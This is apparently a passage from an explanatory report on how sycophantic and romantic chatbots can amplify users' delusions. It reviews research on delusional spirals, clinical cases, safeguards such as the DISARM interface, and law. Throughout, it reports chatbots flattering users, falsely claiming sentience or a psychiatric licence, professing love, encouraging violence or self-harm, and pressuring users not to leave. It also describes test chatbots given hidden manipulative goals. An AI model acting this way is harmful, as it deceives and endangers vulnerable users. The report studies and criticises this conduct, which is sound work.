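The researchers next warned the user that the chatbot might be flattering her, and she estimated how much as she went along. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the rate fell because constant flattery is easy to spot.

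A warned user was more at risk from a chatbot that presented true facts selectively than from one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truth leaves fewer signs of flattery. With the truthful chatbot, the rate of spirals kept rising as more replies were sycophantic, and did not fall when the flattery became constant. The researchers compare the warned user to the judge in an economic model, where a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

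Suspecting a chatbot of flattery doesn't always stop users from believing it. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He followed a chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot was only flattering him, but his delusion continued.

#### What the model assumes

The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. This may be nearly true of someone who has withdrawn from other people, but it isn't true of most users. A single reliable outside source might prevent many spirals.

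The result also depends on what the user believes at the start. She begins undecided, but few people are undecided about whether they live in a false universe. If she started at odds of 1 to 100, like the amateur physicist, the false side would need a lead of 23 items instead of 12. She would also state the sensible opinion far more often than the strange one, and the sycophantic chatbot would agree with her. In this model, flattery strengthens true beliefs as readily as false ones. Real people, though, are more likely to bring up a strange idea that preoccupies them than an ordinary one they take for granted, which would give the chatbot many more chances to encourage the strange idea.

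Someone who stubbornly ignores the chatbot is safer than a conscientious user who takes account of everything it reports. Chandra and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. Their model also doesn't predict whether people would act on their beliefs. It uses 99% confidence to mark the point where someone might do something dangerous, such as cancelling a vaccination.

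### How sycophancy differs from a romantic appeal

Flattery and love both make people feel understood and admired, and the scam workers who mirrored their victims' interests were using agreement to win affection. Both can shut other people out. A woman who talks to a sycophantic chatbot after every argument with her husband will hear that she was right and little about how he might see it. She may start to feel that only the chatbot understands her, even if it never asks for loyalty the way the Character.AI persona did when it told Sewell Setzer to stay faithful.

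A sycophantic chatbot differs from a human lover or a fraudster mainly in that it has no aim of its own. Chandra and colleagues point out that their simulated chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of either possibility, and supports whichever opinion she has just expressed. Sycophancy can therefore make someone more confident in a plan they already have, as Replika's approval may have done for Jaswant Singh Chail, but it doesn't easily explain why a chatbot would make a request that the user never wanted. The companion apps that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye were not being sycophantic, because they resisted what the users wanted to do.

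If a user decides that a chatbot is a conscious being in captivity, a sycophantic chatbot may agree and continue the story by writing what a captive would say, including pleas for help. In a long conversation, it can be hard to tell that these pleas grew out of agreement with the user, because they look like the chatbot's own requests.

One way to test whether a chatbot is only following the user is to see what happens when the user objects. If it is, it should drop the request. Jonathan Gavalas repeatedly told Gemini that he was afraid. Gemini referred him to a crisis line but also kept returning to the plan. That is hard to explain as agreement with what he was saying at the time, though it could have been agreement with the story they had spent weeks building.

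## Whether the chatbot starts the false belief or amplifies it

When a story has grown over weeks of conversation, as Gavalas's did, it is hard to tell which parts came from the user and which from the chatbot. The chatbot made little difference if the user brought the false belief and would have acted on it anyway, but a great deal of difference if it supplied the belief or turned a passing idea into a conviction.

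The closest look at this question comes from research on delusional spirals, which are long exchanges in which the user and chatbot reinforce a false belief that grows more extreme. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who had been through one.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

The researchers found some of the users through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, the support group for people harmed by chatbots. Journalists had already investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events. The researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so the study can't measure how often long conversations lead to delusions.

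Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The shortest log had 125 messages and the longest 121,415, and two users account for nearly half the total. Most of the percentages in the paper are averages of the 19 users' rates, so the longest logs don't dominate them. But the paper pools all users' messages when it analyzes which kinds of message tend to follow others, so those results may largely describe a few people.

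The team read samples of the logs and chose 28 codes, or labels for things a message can do, such as declaring love or claiming to be conscious. A Gemini model then scored every message on the codes that applied to it. To check the model, people labelled 560 of the messages, and their labels matched the model's on 78%. Agreement varied a lot between codes. People confirmed 11 of the 12 messages the model flagged as romantic interest from the chatbot, and 13 of the 14 flagged as claims of sentience. They confirmed only 4 of the 13 flagged as giving the user or their ideas grand significance.

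All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and it misrepresented its sentience or abilities to all of them. The number who expressed romantic interest in it is 19 in the paper's results section but 15 in the discussion, which counts only users who did so at least five times. The lower figure is safer because a single flagged message could be a mistake.

In their summaries of the logs, the researchers listed romantic attachment as a theme for only three users, one of whom planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, came up in nine summaries, and the belief that AI is sentient also came up in nine.

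More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic according to the paper's introduction, or more than 70% according to a later passage. The definition of sycophancy includes any explicit praise or encouragement, such as "Great idea", and summaries of what the user has just said. Both are probably common even when people use a chatbot for tasks like writing cover letters. Without logs from ordinary users, we can't tell whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic. The claim that the user's ideas had historic or cosmic importance is more specific to spirals. The model labelled 37.5% of chatbot messages as making this claim, but if people would confirm only 4 in 13 of those labels, the true share is nearer 12%.

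### What follows a declaration of love

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do the same within the next three messages. The paper gives the increase as 7.4 times, which must refer to odds, because the usual probability was already too high to multiply by 7.4. The study's counts imply that about 31% of three-message stretches would normally contain a romantic message from the chatbot:

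usual odds = 0.31 / 0.69 ≈ 0.45

odds after a declaration = 0.45 × 7.4 ≈ 3.3

probability after a declaration = 3.3 / 4.3 ≈ 77%

The odds that the chatbot would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high, which by the same method is a rise in probability from about a third to two thirds. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, the odds of such a claim were 2.3 times as high, and the odds of romantic interest were 1.5 times as high.

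Part of these increases probably comes from differences between users. Most declarations of love appear in logs where the chatbot is already playing a lover, but the comparison uses all the logs, including those where nobody mentions love. The chatbot might have written something romantic in the next three messages even without the declaration.

Users themselves expressed delusions at 0.4 times the usual rate just after declaring love. This doesn't fit well with the idea that love leads directly to delusion. The low rate may be partly due to the coding rules, which didn't count sexual role play as delusional unless the user claimed, for example, that the chatbot was sentient. A belief that forms over several weeks also wouldn't show up in three messages.

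#### Who moved first

Chatbots sent 45,086 romantic messages and users sent 24,678, but these totals don't show who started the romantic exchanges. The analysis covers only what followed a user's romantic declaration, so it can't distinguish a chatbot that only reciprocated from one that had made romantic advances first.

In the summaries of individual logs, the chatbot seems to start some false beliefs and amplify others. One user had the chatbot play a character from a screenplay and fell in love after it wrote love letters. Another asked it to list the powers in their body, so they had the idea before the chatbot confirmed it. A third relied on the chatbot's incorrect explanation of physics and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. A fourth showed the chatbot articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot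 dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger.

The fourth case counts most against the view that the chatbot only reflects the user, because this user still had doubts and was checking the story with other people.

#### Love and long conversations

Moore and colleagues also compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as 40% of the way through. Messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest were followed by more than twice as many messages as those without it. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient were followed by over 50% more messages than those in which it didn't.

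It is tempting to conclude that love keeps people talking, but this comparison can't show it:

messages remaining = total length × (1 − fraction completed)

If two messages come at the same fraction of their conversations, and one has twice as many messages after it, then its conversation was twice as long. The result would be the same if romance appeared only in conversations that were going to be long anyway.

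### Replies to violent and suicidal thoughts

Two of the researchers checked every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed that 69 were about suicide or self-harm and 82 were about hurting other people.

After the suicidal messages, the chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%. In about 10%, they encouraged self-harm or made it easier. After the violent messages, they discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%. (Another passage gives 17% for encouragement, perhaps because it confused the two figures.)

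These rates are much less certain than they look. The researchers checked all the users' messages by hand but not all the chatbots' replies. In the general check, people confirmed only three of the ten replies the model had flagged as facilitating violence and three of the ten it had flagged as discouraging violence. Also, only two users wrote five or more violent messages, and only three wrote five or more suicidal ones.

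Some individual replies are serious however rare they are. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. The user had already thought of the killings, but the chatbot made them something the couple would do together. The paper also describes someone, probably the same man, who was in love with a chatbot, believed he had to kill OpenAI's employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

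### Who influences whom

Mehta and colleagues used logs from the same project to test whether the chatbots' delusional messages helped predict the users' later ones. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs.

In their statistical model, each delusional message gives a push to later messages, and the push fades:

push after n turns = starting strength × e^(−decay rate × n)

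The researchers estimated a starting strength and a decay rate for each of four kinds of influence. The table applies the formula to their estimates. A push of 1 multiplies the odds of another delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence of a delusional message | At first | After one turn | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
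| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The model fitted the logs much worse when it excluded any influence of chatbots on users (p < 0.001). The chatbots' messages therefore help predict what users will say next, even after accounting for the users' own earlier messages. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echo their users.

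Chatbots' influence on users lasts longer than users' influence on chatbots, as Mehta and colleagues emphasise, but both have nearly disappeared after three turns. A chatbot's influence on itself persists. Averaged over the logs, this influence roughly tripled the odds of the chatbot sending a delusional message, while its influence on the user raised the odds of the user sending one by about half. A chatbot writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, which includes its own earlier claims. The researchers compare the process to a flywheel, in which the user gives a sharp push and the chatbot keeps the delusion going.

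A shared topic could produce these patterns even if neither side influenced the other. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening discussing a theory of time travel, both will make delusional statements until the subject changes, and each statement will help predict the next. The labels also record what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it.

The same method could show whether the chatbot's declarations of love predict the user's later delusions, but so far the researchers have modelled only delusional messages.

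### The same users with different chatbots

It would be unethical to try to make people delusional, but researchers can safely test how a different chatbot would reply in a conversation that has already happened. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs and had other models write the next reply at each point. The users never saw these replies.

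In the excerpts chosen to test for delusional content, 86.2% of the original replies showed it, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and about 70% of those from one version of Grok 4.20. Some of this apparent improvement comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. They picked ones in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%. GPT-5.4's rate is still much lower than this fairer baseline.

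The results for replies that expressed love, friendship or a special bond were similar. The rate was 67.0% in the original logs, 36.0% for GPT-4o on its second attempt and 11.1% for GPT-5.4. Newer or larger models didn't always have lower rates, though. Claude Opus 4.7 gave such replies about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

Each model was answering the same users' messages, and another chatbot would often have answered differently. The messages therefore didn't force the chatbot to agree that it was in love or that the theory was true.

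Longer conversation histories made the chatbot's replies worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and of bonding replies by about six, even after the researchers allowed for how much similar content the chatbot had already written. This is experimental evidence that the conversation affects the chatbot, which is one half of the spiral. It doesn't show whether better replies would have led the users back to reality.

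### What psychiatrists have seen

Clinicians also see patients who never thought to blame a chatbot. They increasingly write about "AI-associated psychosis", which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. It isn't a recognised diagnosis, and they say "associated" to avoid claiming that chatbot use causes the symptoms.

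Aarhus University's *New research* describes the largest clinical search so far, which covered the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings, and found mentions for 126 patients. They judged that chatbot use might have done harm in 38 cases. Eleven of these involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The records also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

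Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks there are many more cases than the 38 the study found. He may be right, since staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots. But staff are also more likely to record a patient's chatbot use when it seems to be causing trouble, so 38 out of 126 is a poor estimate of the risk for patients who use one. The researchers say they haven't shown a direct causal link. Because everyone in the records was already a psychiatric patient, the study provides little evidence about people who were well.

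#### Several causes at once

Case reports include more detail, and usually more than one possible cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital in London. She was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians and had delusions of grandeur. Her parents found that she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers.

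The chatbot's messages closely matched her delusions. But she had also had cold symptoms and no sleep for a week, and she arrived confused, with a racing heart and a slight fever. Fever and confusion can be signs of a physical illness that affects the brain, and a week without sleep could make almost anyone unwell.

The review *Playing with the dials of belief* reports that patients in the published cases often had a history of unstable moods, isolation, insomnia, compulsive internet use or signs of psychosis. Some were taking stimulants or Parkinson's drugs that act on the brain's dopamine system, and others had misused drugs. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these factors raises the risk in the general population. The review also describes people whose main problem was compulsive use of the chatbot. They neglected food, sleep and other people for a project they shared with it, without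 being clearly deluded.

The users Moore and colleagues studied partly fit this description. Sixteen of the 19 wrote at least five messages about feeling alone or misunderstood, and 15 mentioned at least five times that they had, or thought they had, a mental disorder. The disorder could be ADHD or past depression as well as psychosis, and many people who never have a delusion could say the same.

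Sleep loss and isolation are especially hard to interpret, because a chatbot can cause them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that may come before a crisis. If researchers compared only people who slept equally badly, they would miss the part of the chatbot's effect that comes through lost sleep.

### Erotomania

Erotomania, the delusion of being loved, is much older than chatbots. It is also called de Clérambault's syndrome, after a French psychiatrist who described it in the early twentieth century. The supposed lover is often someone of higher status whom the patient barely knows. The patient may read a secret message into a glance or a television appearance, and may take a flat denial as proof that the other person has to hide their feelings.

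Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." By that definition, believing that a chatbot loves you isn't necessarily a delusion. The user of a companion chatbot can read an actual declaration of love, which a patient with erotomania has to invent. Someone who takes it at face value is mistaken about what the words are evidence of, and may change their mind after a good explanation of how language models work. The belief looks more like a delusion if no explanation changes it.

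This makes it harder for a psychiatrist to judge a patient from the belief alone. It also suggests two ways a chatbot could make erotomania worse. It can play the beloved and never give the cold reply that a stranger would. Or it can act as a confidant and assure the patient that somebody else loves them, as the chatbot in Aquilina's case did. The girl may just have had a crush, but a patient with erotomania who asked for the same reassurance might get it every night, while friends would probably have told them to stop.

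### How common the harm is

OpenAI's automated estimate of psychosis or mania, 0.07% of weekly users or about 560,000 people, remains the most quoted figure. But when a condition is rare, even a very accurate tool produces many false alarms:

people flagged = (ill people × share caught) + (well people × share wrongly flagged)

Suppose that 160,000 of 800 million users really showed such signs in a given week, and that the tool caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 of the others:

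160,000 + (799,840,000 × 1/2,000) ≈ 560,000

The tool would produce OpenAI's figure even though more than 70% of the people it flagged were well. The numbers in this example are invented, and OpenAI's tool may be much more accurate. It may also miss people whose messages show no sign of psychosis, such as someone who is psychotic all week but asks only for recipes. Moore and colleagues found false positives on a smaller scale. They checked 133 messages flagged as violent and kept only 82.

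The Danish figure, 38 patients out of nearly 54,000, is also 0.07%, but the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence. OpenAI's figure covers people who showed symptoms, whatever the cause, while the Danish one covers only psychiatric patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot had made things worse.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with it are "affective", meaning that people use them for emotional support, advice or companionship. Most of those conversations may do no harm or some good, so the figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs. It also counts conversations instead of people, so one user who talks to Claude every night adds as much to the total as dozens who each do so once.

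The Human Line Project's almost 300 cases are more relevant here because each involves a person who came to hold a strange belief during long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* adds that reports have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Neither number measures how often such cases occur among chatbot users.

### Users with no known history

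If chatbots only amplify existing illness, previously healthy people should rarely become psychotic while using one. Gavalas had no documented history of mental illness. Moore and colleagues also cite a 2025 case report by Pierre and others of a patient who first became psychotic while using a chatbot.

Such cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone with a psychotic illness has a first episode. If one adult in 5,000 had a first episode each year (a made-up rate), about 160,000 of a chatbot's 800 million users would have one each year, or some 3,000 a week, even if the chatbot caused none of them. The lack of a psychiatric history also doesn't rule out other causes, such as insomnia or a drug.

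*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Neither is proven, but two findings together make amplification quite likely. The replayed conversations show that the user doesn't simply dictate the chatbot's part in a spiral, and Mehta and colleagues' results are what we would expect if that part influenced users. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker.

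### How amplifying a belief can cause an act

A chatbot that only amplifies a false belief may still share responsibility for what follows, since people seldom act on an idea just because they have had it. Mehta and colleagues point out that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that those of people who are ill stand out more for how firmly they are held, how much the person thinks about them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot could increase all three without introducing a new belief.

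Take a man who suspects that he has invented a way to see into the future and is thinking of quitting his job to work on it. He would lose four times as much by quitting if he is wrong as he would gain if he is right. Quitting seems worthwhile to him only if:

chance he is right × 1 > chance he is wrong × 4

He will resign only if he is more than 80% sure that his belief is true. If a chatbot raised his confidence from 60% to 90%, it didn't start the belief, but he wouldn't have resigned without it. Deluded people don't usually do this sort of calculation, but they too may suspect something for years and act only once they are certain.

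Suppose 1,000 people have a similar suspicion, and 10 of them would do something dangerous without a chatbot, but 30 would with one. The chatbot would have caused 20 of the dangerous acts without starting any of the beliefs. Nobody could say which 20, because each of the 30 people already had the belief and might have acted anyway. This is why a person's history of illness doesn't settle whether the chatbot caused what they did.

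A chatbot that amplifies a false belief can also affect what the person does about it. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors thought the chatbot was one of several things that affected how the patient behaved and engaged with treatment. If a trusted chatbot tells a patient that the doctors are wrong, the patient may refuse the drug that would have ended the episode.

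Affection can increase how much a chatbot amplifies a false belief by bringing people back to the chatbot, and the bond can even outlast the belief. Moore and colleagues describe a user who told the chatbot that it was "just an AI" and might have lied, but then promised not to turn their back on it, because a true friend wouldn't do that after one fight.

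## What safeguards and laws do about emotional influence

Lawmakers have mostly asked for warnings that remind users they are talking to a machine. Such warnings can hardly protect someone who has promised to stay loyal to a chatbot even though they think it may have lied. Other safeguards change what the chatbot says, limit who can use it and for how long, or direct users to human help. These safeguards interrupt different steps between attachment and a harmful act. Researchers have tested only a few of them on people.

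### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

A reminder that a chatbot is not human corrects only that one false belief. It could have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a chatbot he believed was a real woman. But most users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to a program, so the reminder gives them no new information.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label on 1,500 British adults. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both of which labeled the content as AI-generated. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

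Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label, but 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. The label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. The experiment used short political conversations, so it can't show what a reminder does after months of romance, but someone in a long relationship with a chatbot is even less likely to learn anything from a reminder.

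Knowing what a chatbot is may also not stop people from responding to it as if it had a mind. Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing a face in a cloud, which people still see even though they know that nothing put it there. Similarly, a message that refers back to a user's bad day can seem caring even when the user knows how it was produced.

In an opinion piece, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people a chatbot isn't human might even harm them. They say people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the bond, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They also think a reminder could distress someone who turned to the chatbot out of loneliness, though it may matter less in a calmer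 conversation. Campos-Castillo points out that one young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. Telling such a person that the chatbot isn't part of the human world might not discourage them.

The researchers' worry is reasonable, but they haven't shown that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot causes the harms they warn of. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports that they call for research on how best to deliver reminders. For now, the case for a clear notice at the start is much stronger than the case for repeating it to someone who already knows.

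### Showing users what the chatbot is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. People who saw the instructions also argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder, though they weren't detectably angrier.

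Smith and colleagues tested DISARM, an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. In their study, 488 American adults asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might try to steer them towards high-risk decisions. Everyone sent at least seven messages, and about half had DISARM running.

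After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged any reply that used a manipulative tactic as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When users clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant words and explained how they might affect the reader and what hidden motive they might serve. A summary showed how many replies had used a tactic so far.

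Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. Participants who used DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, by 0.84 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). DISARM had a smaller effect, about half a standard deviation, on whether they planned to follow the chatbot's advice. Smith and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone later followed it.

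DISARM therefore mainly helps stop a chatbot's suggestions from becoming false beliefs, and it may also make users less likely to act on such beliefs. Users didn't need to confront the chatbot to benefit. They challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and about 40% showed no resistance.

The experiment didn't include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether DISARM would also make people reject good advice. The opening notice alone could make someone suspicious of everything that follows. Smith and colleagues also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so we don't know which of them helped.

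A bigger problem is that DISARM didn't have to detect manipulation, because it could read the tactic the chatbot planned before writing each reply. A company could build something similar into its own chatbot, but an independent safety tool would usually see only the text. A language model tested on the text alone was unreliable. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, two people who labelled 100 replies scored between 0.35 and 0.49 for agreement with each other. The language model scored no more than 0.11 for agreement with them.

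There may also be no hidden plan to disclose. Nobody seems to have given Gemini the goal of sending Jonathan Gavalas to a storage facility, so showing him its instructions might not have exposed the story as false. But if a company has told its companion app to keep users talking, a notice saying "This character is instructed to discourage you from leaving" would give users information that "This is an AI" doesn't. The notice would depend on the company describing its instructions honestly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit.

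Even an accurate notice may become less effective as people get used to it. Someone in love with a chatbot might also treat it like a disapproving friend's criticism of their partner. Neither experiment tested attached users or lasted beyond one session.

### Changing what the chatbot says

Developers can try to prevent attachment by training a chatbot not to profess love. They can also try to prevent the false belief that it is sentient by training it not to say so. The steering trial supports the first approach, since colder versions of the model produced less attachment. The replayed conversations show that some newer models profess love much less often than GPT-4o did, but they don't show that the original users would have been safer with those models.

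Companies also need ways to measure how clingy or distant a model is. Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, assessed 32 models with a questionnaire psychologists use to measure anxiety and avoidance in adult relationships. They also created friendship and romance scenarios, including conflicts, to see how these tendencies appear in conversation. A test like this could help a developer find a model that begs for reassurance, but it doesn't measure how much warmth is good for a particular user.

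*Limits on role play* are meant to keep users from coming to believe a story is real. A disclaimer inside the story may not be enough. In Gavalas, Gemini alternated between reminding the user that it was role-playing and insisting that everything was real. A stronger limit would end the story when the user stops treating it as fiction. This is difficult because users may ask whether a story is real as part of the story, and many adults use these products to write fiction.

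Character.AI relies heavily on its characters being fictional, saying that they are intended for role play and that every chat includes a prominent disclaimer. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, a character called Emilie allegedly told a user that it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Such a claim directly contradicts the disclaimer. Preventing characters from claiming a real licence would be much simpler than judging whether a user still knows that a romance is fictional.

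*Removing pressure at farewell* limits how long an attached user keeps listening to the chatbot. The farewell experiments on companion apps support this, and users lose very little because they can still continue the conversation. But most conversations don't contain a farewell, so this safeguard wouldn't affect most of what a companion says.

For romance-baiting, the chatbot's maker could instead have it refuse to help the criminal. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, built a filter that tries to block requests for help manipulating someone but still help people who think they are being manipulated. It did better than a general safety instruction on 110 test prompts, but the test used a small model and another AI judged the results. A scammer could also hide the purpose of a request. The filters that the scam researchers tested on friendly messages failed completely.

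### Breaks, crisis referral and age limits

Breaks could weaken a delusional spiral by giving users time to sleep or talk to someone else. They might also improve the chatbot's replies, but only if the chatbot starts afresh afterward. In the replay tests, adding earlier messages made models more likely to write delusional or bonding replies, and those messages remain if the user returns to the same conversation. None of these tests shows that a prompt to take a break makes people stop.

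Crisis referral comes late, when someone may be about to hurt themselves. Gavalas received referrals, but Gemini then returned to the plan for his death. A hotline number is more likely to help if the chatbot also stops the story and keeps refusing to resume it. The lawsuits can't show how often referral works, because cases where it works rarely end up in court.

Age limits are meant to prevent emotional influence before it begins. Character.AI says it has removed open-ended chats for American users under 18, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The change could affect many people, since state officials cite 2.1 million American Character.AI accounts whose users declared that they were under 18, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026).

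That figure relies on the ages users declare, so it leaves out a 15-year-old who enters a false birth date. Stricter checks catch more of these users but require adults to prove their age, often by giving more personal information to a company that already holds their private conversations. Companies may have to adopt stricter checks anyway. Italy fined Replika €5 million under European privacy law, partly over its age checks, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

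### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system.

The ban addresses emotional influence more directly than the disclosure rule, but it is harder to apply. A companion chatbot that acts hurt when a user says goodnight may be manipulative without causing significant harm. After a serious case, a regulator would struggle, as courts do, to separate the chatbot's influence from an existing illness. The disclosure rule is easier to enforce, but a company can follow it without reducing its chatbot's influence, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment shows.

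The EU already requires more disclosure in political advertising, where advertisers must name their sponsor and explain how they use any personal data to target people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest using these rules as a model for persuasive chatbots. A similar rule for companion chatbots could require companies to say whether they have instructed or trained a chatbot to prolong conversations or sell upgrades.

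California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*. It excludes customer service bots, video game features and common voice assistants. The wording might well cover a general assistant like Gemini that a user treats as a partner, though companies may dispute that.

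Under the law, companies must tell users that a companion is an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. For minors, companies must always disclose this, give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent certain explicit content. Mills reports that people can also sue under the law without waiting for a regulator.

The three-hour interval between reminders is rather long. People reportedly spend about an hour a day on Character.AI, so a typical teenager might never see a reminder. Those who talk for most of the night would see several, but they may also be the most attached and so the least likely to stop.

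New York also asks companies to remind users that companions aren't real, according to WUWM, a Milwaukee public radio station. A separate bill, which the New York Senate passed in May 2026, would prevent operators from escaping liability just by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Character.AI has used a similar defence in Pennsylvania, arguing, among other things, that someone who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval when Mondaq reported on it.

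That principle is sensible for emotional influence too. A label that doesn't protect users shouldn't by itself shield the company from liability. But a court should still consider whether the user understood the label, because someone who knowingly took part in a story is in a different position from someone the chatbot deceived.

### How regulators are using older laws

U.S. state attorneys general have relied mainly on consumer protection laws written before companion chatbots existed. These laws generally concern unfair or deceptive business practices, so a state may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Forty-two attorneys general warned AI companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might break such laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also opened an inquiry using its power to demand information from companies. Opening such an inquiry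 does not mean the FTC is accusing them of breaking the law.

Kentucky sued Character.AI's developer in January 2026, alleging that its chatbot preyed on children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. The company said it was reviewing the allegations and that its protections for minors went well beyond what the law required. Pennsylvania's suit over Emilie, filed in May, concerns the unlawful practice of medicine.

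On 14 October, eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable users in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Most of these unproven allegations are about what ChatGPT told people to do or believe, whether or not they felt affection for it.

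Character.AI's developer has filed for bankruptcy protection, which its chief executive attributed to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company continued to operate while it looked for a buyer.

Voluntary safeguards may not last if a company is sold. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's restrictions on minors were incomplete and that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They asked that any sale include protections for children and users' data.

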